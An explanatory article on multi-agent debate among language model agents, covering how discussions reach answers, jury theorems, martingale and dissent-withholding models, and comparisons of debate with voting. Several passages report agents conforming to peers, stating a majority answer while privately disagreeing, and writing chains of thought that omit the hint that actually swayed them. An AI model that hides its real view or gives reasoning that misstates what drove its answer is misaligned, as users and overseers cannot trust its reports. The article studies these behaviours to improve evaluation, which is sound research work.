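# Judging the reliability of group discussions among language model agents

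## How a discussion among language model agents produces a final answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. In a discussion, several agents answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. A rule then turns their last answers into a single one. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate", whether or not the agents argue opposite sides. The hope, borrowed from juries and committees, is that comparing several attempts at a problem will expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in a single attempt.

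People who receive the result often see only the last line, such as "All three agents chose D." This may mean that the three agents worked out D separately, that one did and the other two copied it, or that all three began with the same mistake.

### The standard procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version of the procedure that most later studies start from. In one of their illustrations, three agents answer a multiple-choice question. Each face of a cube has a positive integer on it, and each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The eight products add up to 1001. What do the six numbers on the faces add up to: (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 or (D) 31? The answer is D. The sum of the corner products equals the product of three sums, one for each pair of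 opposite faces, and 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31.

Each agent first answers alone. In the illustration, the first agent chose A, the second C and the third D. These answers make up round 0 (Du and colleagues call it round 1), and the majority answer is the initial vote. Here there was no majority, so voting alone would not have produced an answer.

The software then pastes the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt, along with the question and an instruction to use that reasoning as advice and give an updated answer. Every agent writes a new response. In the cube example, all three chose D this time. Most systems allow two or three rounds. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu describe the usual stopping rule, which ends the discussion at a preset last round, or earlier if the agents reach a consensus. To check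 for consensus, a small program or another model must first extract each agent's answer from its text, and that step can also go wrong.

After the last round, the system must turn the agents' responses into one answer, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose three agents end on D, D and C. A majority vote returns D. A consensus rule calls for another round, or reports disagreement if no rounds remain. A judge, which may be another model or a person, reads the responses and may pick C if the argument for it looks better.

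Designs also differ in which agents' responses each agent reads. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares a version in which every agent sees all the others' responses, a sparse version in which each sees only some of them, and a centralised version in which one agent gathers the responses and writes the update. Its agents all revise at the same time, but in other systems they speak in turn, so later speakers have read the earlier responses. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) surveys 20 studies and finds further variations, including assigned personas, such as a domain expert, and moderators that draft proposals or decide which agent speaks next.

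Some consumer products look similar, but their models don't revise their answers after reading one another's. For example, according to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the search company Perplexity sends one query to three models and has a synthesiser tabulate where they agree and differ. The cooperative procedure also differs from the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a safety method. Du and colleagues point out that agents in that debate make their case to humans, who judge the outcome.

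### What the first study reported

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests over two rounds with three agents, all instances of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a model now long out of date. On one hundred arithmetic expressions, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among three agents got 69.0%, and discussion got 81.8%. On one hundred grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, discussion raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, while asking a single agent to criticise and revise its own answer lowered it to 57.7%.

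The gap between discussion and voting is large on arithmetic. On word problems it is four points, which could easily be noise because the reported margins are nearly four points on each figure. No voting figure was given for MMLU, and the stated reason was that individual responses in the factual tasks were hard to compare. That reason is odd because MMLU responses are letters from A to D. Later work disagrees about the source of the gains. Choi and colleagues credit most of them to the vote alone, while *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports a persistent advantage over voting for one small model and little for another.

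The 2023 study also contains cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote cannot explain. In other cases, discussion replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one word problem, a concertgoer reports an audience of 48, overstating the true number by 20%. One agent divided 48 by 1.2 and correctly got 40, while the other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. After reading the second agent's solution, the first wrote that it was incorrect, but then repeated its calculation and gave 38.4 as its own answer, leaving the group without a correct answer after a single exchange. Du and colleagues acknowledged that discussions typically converged on one answer, which the models affirmed confidently even when it was wrong.

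### Why agreement looks like evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet made precise the intuition that several agreeing answers deserve more trust than one. He considered voters who choose independently between two alternatives, each with the same probability, above one half, of being right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

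If three voters choose independently between two alternatives and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A unanimous vote is more reliable. All three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so when they all agree, they are right with probability 0.343 / 0.370, or about 93%.

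If the three agents always err together, they are right on the same 70% of questions and wrong on the same 30%. The majority is then right 70% of the time, and so is a unanimous verdict, because the second and third votes repeat the first. Real groups fall somewhere between this case and full independence. One way to express where a group falls is its number of effective independent voters, which is how many independent voters would correct errors as well as the group does. The final tally alone doesn't show whether three votes for D were independent or repeated a single vote.

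Language model agents' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated even before discussion begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that voters who never meet can still have correlated errors if they share evidence or training. Three instances of one model share nearly everything, and Estornell and Liu argue that even different models are likely to hold the same misconceptions because their training data overlap. The word "independent" therefore needs careful reading in this literature. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), for example, states that its agents answer round 0 "independently" only in the sense that they do not communicate.

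The agents lose any remaining independence when they read one another's answers. From round 1 onwards, each answer depends on text that contains the others, so Condorcet's arithmetic no longer applies to the vote count. This need not make the group less accurate. In the cube example, two agents moved to the right answer after reading a peer's response, which is the purpose of the procedure. But the final three-to-nil vote was not three independent pieces of evidence for D, and an observer who treats it that way will be overconfident.

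Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a subject had to pick the line that matched another in length after hearing several of the experimenter's confederates pick an obviously wrong one. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, put Asch's error rate at 36.8% on the trials where the group was wrong. In their own experiment with 210 people, the rate was 33%, and 25% when correct answers earned money. Most answers were therefore correct despite the group, and *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that retellings of Asch tend to leave this out.

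Asch's subjects spoke in front of the group, so embarrassment may account for part of the effect. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, removed the audience. They seated 144 students in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and paid them for accurate estimates of facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student estimated each quantity five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and no information about their peers' estimates for the rest. Seeing the others' estimates sharply reduced the spread and made the students more confident, but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The spread and the error hardly changed when students did not see this information. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues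 (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed data from 2,885 people and found that social influence is not always harmful, because its effect depends on the estimates people start with and on how centralised the network of influence is.

Language models can also conform to a group, even though they have no reputation to protect. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes a test in which models answered alone and then learned that several peers unanimously preferred another answer. Models that gave up a correct answer mostly switched to the one their peers preferred. If they had only lost confidence, their new answers would have been spread across the remaining options.

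### Three things that "reliable" can mean

People who call a group answer reliable may mean that it is correct, that the agents would reach it again in a fresh discussion, or that the recorded reasons support it. In practice, answers sometimes meet one of these standards but not another, and checking one gives little evidence about the others.

A group whose members share a misconception can return the same wrong answer in every run, which makes it repeatable but useless. Another group may be right once and wrong in the next three runs, because the outcome depends on which agent happened to produce which argument first. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, meaning the same behaviour when a system runs again under identical conditions, as separate from capability, and argues that improving capability does not automatically improve consistency. *Reliability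 Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea to whether a rerun reaches the same outcome by a similar path.

The third sense matters most where a person has to defend the decision afterwards. Another word problem from Du and colleagues shows how a correct answer can fall short in this sense. John arm-wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them, so he loses to 4. One agent first answered 25 and the other answered 4. In the next round, the first agent wrote that the solution giving 4 contained a calculation error, then calculated 4 itself. A round later, it wrote that the answer was 4, which one agent had calculated incorrectly and the other correctly. Both agents ended with the correct answer, but half of the record makes no sense as a justification for it.

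Even if every message were coherent, a model's stated reasons might not explain how it reached its answer. Models often write out a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer. Researchers call this written reasoning unfaithful when it does not reflect what actually produced the answer. They usually test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that someone favours option B. They then take the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

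In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 53.9% overall for sycophancy hints, which invite a model to side with someone else's view and are the kind closest to a peer's message. The exact rates deserve some caution because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but that difference is too small to explain the 46.1% of sycophancy-influenced answers that didn't acknowledge the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in leading models without planted hints.

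The written steps can still affect the answer. Researchers can test this by inserting an error into a chain of thought and seeing whether the model's continuation follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and concludes that the causal role of the text varies with the difficulty of the task. In a discussion, an agent may write that it has rechecked the calculation and now agrees with its peers. That may be true, or the agent may have switched because two peers answered D. Finding out which takes an experiment, because the transcript records only what the agent wrote.

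### What to save

Any later check depends on what the operator kept. A rerun produces a new discussion and cannot restore the old one, so the record has to exist from the start. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring the entire trajectory of an agent for a similar reason: the final result alone does not show how the agent acted on the way there. For a discussion, the record should include:

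- Every agent's answer in every round, round 0 included. Without round 0 nobody can tell whether the discussion rescued the initial vote, ruined it or left it alone.
- The full messages, both as each agent wrote them and as its peers received them. These can differ. With larger groups, Du and colleagues had a model summarise the responses before passing them on, and a fact may disappear at that point without any agent having dropped it.
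- The speaking order, and who could see whose messages. In long discussions the same researchers noticed that models attended mainly to the most recent text, so position alone may give a message weight.
- All prompts, word for word, with any personas. Wording that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer discussions and better final answers in the 2023 tests.
- The exact version of each model, and its settings, above all the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the random seed where the provider offers one.
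- The number of rounds allowed, the rule for stopping early, the method for reading an answer out of a response, and the rule or judge that chose the final answer, with the judge's own prompt and output.

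## Why agents can come to agree without becoming more accurate

Agents that adopt one another's answers end up agreeing, whether or not those answers are right. Two mathematical models describe how this can happen. Choi and colleagues proposed the first to explain why a simple vote did about as well as debate in most of their experiments. In that model, discussion brings the agents closer to agreement but leaves each agent's average chance of being right unchanged. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed the second in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. In their model, agents can hide their disagreement, and a correct minority can win over the group only if its members speak up often enough.

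### Discussion as counting

In the first model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. For example, if the agent's numbers are 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the only other answer, it answers correctly with probability 3/5. Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those parameters and then uses them to draw an answer, which gives the same overall probability. The random draw represents the randomness in a language model's output.

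In each round, the agent counts the answers it reads and adds the counts to its own numbers. Suppose it reads one answer, from a peer with the same belief. The peer is right with probability 0.6, in which case the numbers become (4, 2) and the agent's chance of answering correctly rises to 0.667. The peer is wrong with probability 0.4, in which case the numbers become (3, 3) and the chance falls to 0.5. The average chance is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before the agent read the answer.

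A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which changes with each bet but stays the same on average. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. The belief may still rise or fall a lot in a particular discussion, but these changes cancel out over many discussions.

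However, agreement does increase. Two agents that both start at (3, 2) give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If both then read the same peer's answer, the probability becomes 0.556 when the peer was right and 0.5 when it was wrong, or 0.533 on average. If they keep reading the same stream of answers, the average probability of agreement rises towards 0.6, while each agent's average chance of being right stays at 0.6.

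The group's vote can even get slightly worse. If five agents start at (3, 2), their initial majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. Suppose each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and answers again. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is now right only 66.7% of the time, because all five have been influenced by the same round 0 answers, which by chance may have been mostly right or mostly wrong.

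Whether the proof applies depends on how the agents are set up. It applies to identical agents that all read one another, since they start with the same numbers and add the same counts. It may not apply to three agents in a chain, because the middle one reads more answers than the others. When the agents differ but all read one another, an individual's belief may drift, although Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent's numbers add up to the same total.

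A larger simplification is that the content of the messages has no effect. Each answer is drawn at random from a peer's belief, and a complete proof and a lucky guess each add one to the count. An agent that could tell them apart would not follow this rule. The theorem therefore shows that counting answers doesn't improve accuracy on average, but leaves open whether reading arguments does.

### Voting against debate on seven benchmarks

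Choi and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, in groups of five identical agents. They used 100 arithmetic expressions, 300 grade-school word problems, and multiple-choice questions on professional medicine, formal logic, everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). In the seventh task, HH-RLHF, the agents had to pick the more helpful and less harmful of two texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the initial vote and in the vote after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers.

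| Task | Qwen, initial vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, initial vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Word problems | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
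| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

This was the best of nine debate variants for Qwen on average, but it scored three points lower than voting. For Llama, a variant in which each agent read only some of the others' responses did slightly better, at 69.9%. A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1% and a single Llama agent 62.0%, so most of the benefit of using five agents came without any discussion.

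The averages obscure differences between tasks. Qwen's debate lost heavily to voting on arithmetic and word problems, but was level or ahead on the other five tasks, averaging 70.3% against 69.1% for voting. Some of these leads are tiny. On the 126-question formal logic test, debate led by two questions, but the paper also gives its score as 52.4%, which would put voting ahead. Debate's lead on common sense was larger, at 2.7 points, but Llama's debate lost by more than five points on the same questions. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B and with GPT-4, voting and the best debate variant were within about a point of each other on every task tested.

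Choi and colleagues' results differ from Du and colleagues' 2023 results partly because the two studies extracted answers from the agents' text differently. When Choi and colleagues applied the earlier study's extraction method to Qwen's answers to word problems, debate scored higher than voting, 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored higher, 94.0% to 88.7%.

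The evidence for the martingale is mixed. Qwen's average accuracy per agent stayed between 80.2% and 80.3% over five rounds on the medical questions, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The published series also seems to begin after the first exchange. Qwen working alone scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but its agents averaged only 54.0% at round 1. On word problems, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. If these figures are comparable, the first exchange lowered accuracy substantially, which would not be expected under a martingale. Choi and colleagues also tested the theory more directly, and the results fit it better. They ran the next round of a formal logic discussion five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

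They also tried to make discussion favour correct answers. When agents kept any correct answer they had given, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 82.9%, but this requires an answer key. Two practical rules used the previous round's majority instead. In one, agents that already agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, each agent copied the majority with 30% probability. Both rules brought the two-round average to about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from the initial vote.

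### When correct answers carry more weight

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) changes the counting rule so that agents give more weight to answers from more confident peers. Suppose that, for the agent at (3, 2), a correct answer adds 2 to its numbers and a wrong one adds 1. Its chance of answering correctly, currently 0.6, becomes 5/7 with probability 0.6 and 1/2 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.629. The agent now improves on average with each round. If the wrong answers are the confident ones, and so add 2 while correct answers add 1, the average falls to 0.571. Whether the agent improves therefore depends on whether the more confident answers tend to be correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead adds a "private critique" that each agent makes of the arguments it has read. In that model, accuracy also rises on average if the critique favours the truth more strongly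 than the agent's current belief does.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves that debate is more accurate than the initial vote under certain assumptions. In the paper's model, every response reflects an underlying interpretation of the task. In the concert problem from the 2023 study, for example, the two agents took the 20% as a share of different numbers. For each interpretation, each agent in the model estimates how likely every response would be and multiplies those likelihoods together. It then favours the interpretation that best explains the whole set of responses.

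Whether one correct response can turn the group depends on how much more likely that response is under the right interpretation than under the wrong one. Suppose an agent initially finds two interpretations equally plausible, then reads four wrong responses, each three times as likely under the wrong interpretation. The odds are now 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong interpretation. A correct response that is three times as likely under the right interpretation only lowers those odds to 27 to 1. But if the correct response shows its reasoning so clearly that it is 200 times as likely under the right interpretation, the odds become about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the right one.

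Hu and colleagues assume that at least one round-0 response follows the right interpretation, which excludes groups in which every agent starts with the same misconception. They also assume that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, but acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases may violate this. Estornell and Liu had earlier modelled responses in the same way and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the probability that a round changes the favoured interpretation falls to zero, and that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

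The experiments by Hu and colleagues fit both accounts. They compared a vote among seven copies of a model with a debate of up to ten rounds, across six sets of tasks. Debate scored higher in 15 of 22 comparisons, voting scored higher in six, and one was a tie. Gemini-2.0-Flash improved from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of models as judges, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a reasoning test. Many of the other differences are smaller than their margins of error. On JudgeBench, another test of judging, the number of correct agents varied widely at round 0, but by round 2 most groups had either all seven agents right or all seven wrong.

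*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the two theorems by applying them to different situations. Exchanges between similar agents neither help nor hurt on average, while exchanges that include a correct and informative response can improve the group. This is logically sound but hard to use, because an operator without the answer key can't tell whether such a response is present. The paper's comparisons of voting and debate gave mixed results. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 86.4% with a vote among seven responses and 74.8% with three agents debating. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with debate than with voting on the hardest problems, at 86.4% against 84.7%.

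Voting doesn't fix shared errors either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Every debate arrangement in that study scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its own strongest member.

### Hidden disagreement and the critical rate

The model by Mansuri and colleagues separates what an agent would answer in private from what it tells the group. There are two possible answers, one correct. In each round, every agent reads several peers' statements and notes which answer has the majority. If the majority matches its private answer, it states that answer. If not, it either goes along with the majority or speaks up. Four rates govern what happens:

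- The withholding rate c is the probability that an agent states the majority's answer although its private answer differs.
- The internalization rate a is the probability that an agent which has withheld then adopts the majority's answer in private as well.
- The reconsideration rate ρ is the probability that an agent which states its own answer thinks again when everyone it reads disagrees. If only a third of the statements disagree, the probability is a third of ρ.
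- The last rate, r, is the probability that an agent which thinks again ends up with the right answer.

The hardest case for discussion is a very large group in which almost everyone is wrong. If 100 agents in such a group are privately right, and a = 0.5, ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and c = 0.4, then 40 of them withhold their answers, and half of those (20) come to accept the wrong answer. The other 60 speak up. Everyone they read disagrees with them, so they all reconsider, and 12 end up wrong.

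Their statements also reach other agents. Each statement prompts one reader to reconsider on average, so 60 statements lead to 60 reconsiderations, 48 of which end in the right answer. The correct minority loses 32 members and gains 48, growing from 100 to 116. With c = 0.7, 70 members withhold, and 35 of them accept the wrong answer. Of the 30 who speak up, 6 change to the wrong answer, while the statements from all 30 win over 24 other agents. The minority therefore loses 41 members and gains 24, shrinking to 83.

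The same bookkeeping gives the general formula. Each statement of the right answer leads, on average, to ρ reconsiderations by the speaker and ρ among its readers. The first kind costs the minority a member with probability 1 − r, and the second gains it one with probability r. The net gain per statement is γ = ρ(2r − 1), which Mansuri and colleagues call the net correction rate. A share 1 − c of the minority makes such statements, while a share c × a goes silent and converts. The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than c × a, which means that c must be below

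c* = γ / (γ + a).

In the example, γ = 0.6 and c* = 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.545, so 0.4 is below the critical rate and 0.7 is above it. The calculations above assume that a statement affects its readers immediately, but in the model the effect comes one round later. Including this delay slows the growth to about 11% per round and the decline to about 13%, but does not change the critical rate.

Withholding alone does not keep a group wrong. If agents never internalize what they say (a = 0), c* is 1, because they keep the right answer in private until they next speak up. If reconsideration is no better than a coin toss, γ is zero or less and the correct minority can't grow at all. When γ is above zero, a group in which everyone is right stays right at any withholding rate, and a group that starts with enough correct agents will become entirely correct, even above c*. Withholding mainly removes the chance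 of recovering from a wrong majority.

### Estimating the rates from real discussions

Mansuri and colleagues gave groups of five identical agents a hiring problem with two candidates. The better candidate had more positive findings overall, but the shared briefing favoured the other by three findings to one. Each agent also had private findings. The researchers gave between zero and three agents enough private findings to identify the better candidate alone, while the rest would initially choose the wrong one. This set the initial accuracy at 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%. In each of three rounds, every agent then stated a recommendation and could reveal one private finding.

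In every round, the researchers used a separate query to get each agent's private answer, which no peer would see. If an agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority, they counted an opportunity to dissent. If the agent then stated the majority's answer, they counted withholding, and if its new private answer had also moved to the majority, they counted internalization as well. They estimated γ from how often agents that faced disagreement changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They used a statistical model that let the rates vary between tasks to estimate a range of plausible values for c, a and γ. In simulated logs with known rates, this method reliably showed which side of the threshold c* a group was on when c was far from it, but was right only about half the time when c was at the threshold.

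The measure of withholding includes cases where an agent reads a new finding, changes its mind and joins the majority, because the agent's previous private answer was different. Among models that reason before answering, the agent's private answer had also changed in most rounds counted as withholding, and the visible evidence supported the majority. A high measured rate can therefore reflect persuasion as well as concealment.

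The study tested nine models, from the older gpt-4o-mini to gemini-3.8-flash, under three sets of instructions. One told agents to be honest even when everyone else disagreed, another gave no guidance on this, and the third told them that the team valued agreement and that contradicting the team would have bad consequences. Withholding increased with the pressure to agree. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the further the withholding rate was above that combination's critical rate, the less discussion improved on the group's initial vote.

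The models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, yet they were above their critical rate under all three instructions. Their private answers tended to move with their statements, and this high internalization rate lowered c*. When the researchers turned reasoning off (or to its lowest setting, in one case), the gain from discussion increased in all six models they tried. Withholding did not change consistently, internalization fell or stayed the same, and net correction rose.

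This result is surprising because reasoning usually helps a model working alone. Mansuri and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes agents more likely to accept the majority's answer in private and less open to a minority's. Part of the internalization figures may have another explanation. The public statement and the private answer come from separate queries that contain much the same information, so a model that weighs this information consistently will give matching answers. That would not explain the larger gains, which may be related to which facts the agents revealed. Reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice, whereas gpt-4o-mini more often shared the decisive evidence but then used it less well.

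In an experiment with four of the models, the researchers tested whether withholding private answers causes the loss. They recorded their own predictions, then had software rewrite the agents' public answers. When the software replaced every statement with the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared, so silencing dissent is clearly harmful. When it replaced every statement with the agent's private answer, the gain increased only for gpt-4o-mini. The three newer models, including gemini-3.8-flash, already said in public what they answered in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

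The same relation between withholding and gain appeared in two other tests that split facts between agents, HiddenBench and a medical diagnosis test called MedEInst. It was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents had to combine facts from several documents. Net correction there was negative in every setting, so the model predicted no recovery from a wrong majority, yet groups still gained from discussion. MuSiQue's answers are free text, so wrong agents often disagree with one another and a correct answer needs fewer supporters to lead. The model also underestimated recoveries elsewhere because its equations don't include facts, and a real group can change course when someone reveals a decisive fact.

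The model's assumption that agents are more likely to reconsider the more disagreement they see also looks doubtful, because it held in only a minority of settings in the logs. The experiments used short discussions between identical agents, with messages limited to a recommendation and at most one finding. Free-form argument might produce different rates. A private answer is what a language model writes when told that nobody will see it, and it may not reflect a belief held inside the model.

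### Where the models agree and differ

The two models coincide when agents never withhold and reconsideration is as likely to end in the wrong answer as the right one. In that case, γ is zero and a correct minority neither grows nor shrinks on average. Discussion then changes who agrees with whom without favouring the right answer. In both models, discussion becomes useful only when agents with right answers persuade others more often than agents with wrong answers do.

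Choi and colleagues treat neutrality as the normal result when similar agents exchange answers, while Mansuri and colleagues estimate the degree of correction separately for each setting and allow it to be positive or negative. The experiments behind the two models also differed in what agents could learn from each other. In the seven-benchmark comparison, all five agents had the same question and the same information, so a peer could offer only another attempt at the question. In the hiring problem, peers had facts that an agent could not get by thinking longer, and a vote on the initial answers could not combine those facts.

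The models also have different implications for whether to tell agents to speak up. In the counting model, this instruction has no effect because every answer is already public. In the withholding model, it can move a group across the threshold, provided that agents were hiding correct answers.

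## How to find out what the discussion changed

Whether discussion helps depends on the models, the questions and the instructions, so an operator has to measure its effect in each system. The operator first compares the final answers with the initial vote, then with the answers the same agents give when they reconsider on their own. The operator then sorts every changed answer by whether it went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. This requires test questions with known answers, preferably questions similar to those the group will face in use.

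### Compare with the initial vote

The initial vote requires no extra model calls and is a better baseline than a single agent. If one agent scores 75%, a vote among five scores 76% and the discussion ends at 77%, then exchanging messages added at most one point of the two-point gain over a single agent. In Choi and colleagues' tests, voting matched or beat most debates, which shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

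A discussion also uses more computation than a vote on the agents' first answers. Three agents that answer once and revise twice make nine calls to a model, which could instead produce nine separate answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches with 23 models. Discussion beat a single agent by 3.3 percentage points on grade-school word problems, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on common-sense questions, but it had no advantage over a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model. In a further test with groups of different models, almost all the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%.

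*PACE* (2026) lists several audits with similar results. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling with a vote matched or beat discussion in 93% of the settings where both methods had the same context budget. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of tool-using agents and found that adding agents helped less as the underlying model improved, and hurt performance once the model's own score passed about 45%.

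### Compare with agents that cannot see their peers

An answer that changes during a discussion might have changed anyway, because models are partly random and a request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong. The no-peer control measures how often this happens by having the same agents answer again with the same instructions but without their peers' messages.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* applied this control on a large scale. Five agents, all instances of GPT-4o, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection. They disagreed on 1,048, eight of which had no later data. The remaining 1,040 questions gave 5,200 agent-question pairs, one for each agent on each question.

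For every pair, the researchers ran three separate calls that started from the same round 0 answer. Each prompt repeated the question, showed the agent its earlier answer and asked it to reconsider. In the no-peer condition, the prompt contained nothing else. In the answers-only condition, it also listed the four peers' answers, and in the full condition it included their reasoning as well.

The agents changed 1,923 of their 5,200 answers (37.0%) without any peers, 46.9% after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.6% after also reading their peers' reasoning. Someone who saw only the full discussion might attribute every change to the peers, although the peers raised the rate by less than 14 percentage points.

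The researchers then excluded every answer that had changed in the no-peer call. Of the 3,277 that had stayed the same, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer in the answers-only condition. This rate is an estimate of peer influence, because each agent had just one no-peer call. An answer that stayed the same in that call might have changed in another, and some random changes would match a peer's answer by chance. The rate also leaves out unstable answers that a peer did influence. Repeating the no-peer call several times would reduce both problems.

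The control must use the same wording as the discussion. In a separate test on 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. An operator who told the model to answer again in the control but to reconsider in the discussion would wrongly attribute the effect of the wording to the peers.

Peer messages also make the prompt longer, which may disturb an agent regardless of their content. To test for this, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave some agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. If relevant and unrelated messages have the same effect on accuracy, the agents are probably gaining nothing from the content. In their study of three small models, discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as revision without peer messages,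 and accuracy was equal or lower.

### Sort each agent's changes by direction

The same GPT-4o experiment shows why the number of changes is a poor measure of their value. The table sorts three groups of changed answers by direction.

| Group of changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable without peers, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
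| Stable in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents reconsidering alone corrected about 1.6 wrong answers for each right answer they changed to a wrong one. When agents saw only their peers' answers and adopted one, the ratio was about 1.2, and a third of the adoptions replaced one wrong answer with another, which can increase agreement without making any agent more accurate. The changes agents made after reading their peers' reasoning did slightly more harm than good, but these agents had all resisted two earlier requests to change, so the result doesn't show the typical effect of reading reasoning.

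On average, individual agents did benefit from the full discussion. The group did not benefit beyond what the agents achieved by reconsidering alone.

| Condition | Average agent accuracy, disputed questions | Majority accuracy, all 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| No peers | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers only | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
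| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full discussion used 57% more tokens than the no-peer control and produced the same group accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a small gain or loss remains possible. Accuracy was equal even though the majority changed from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

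Individual gains can vanish in this way because the result of a vote depends only on which answer has the most support. Suppose five agents discuss three questions, and the agents who are wrong on a question all give the same wrong answer. On question A, discussion raises the number of right agents from zero to two, so the majority is still wrong. On question B, the number rises from three to five, but the majority was already right. On question C, it falls from three to two, and the majority becomes wrong. In total, the agents give nine right answers instead of six, but the group is right on one question instead of two.

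Discussion may be especially likely to waste gains like this, because agents tend to move towards answers that many peers already hold. Some of the agents that switch to the right answer therefore join majorities that would have been right without them.

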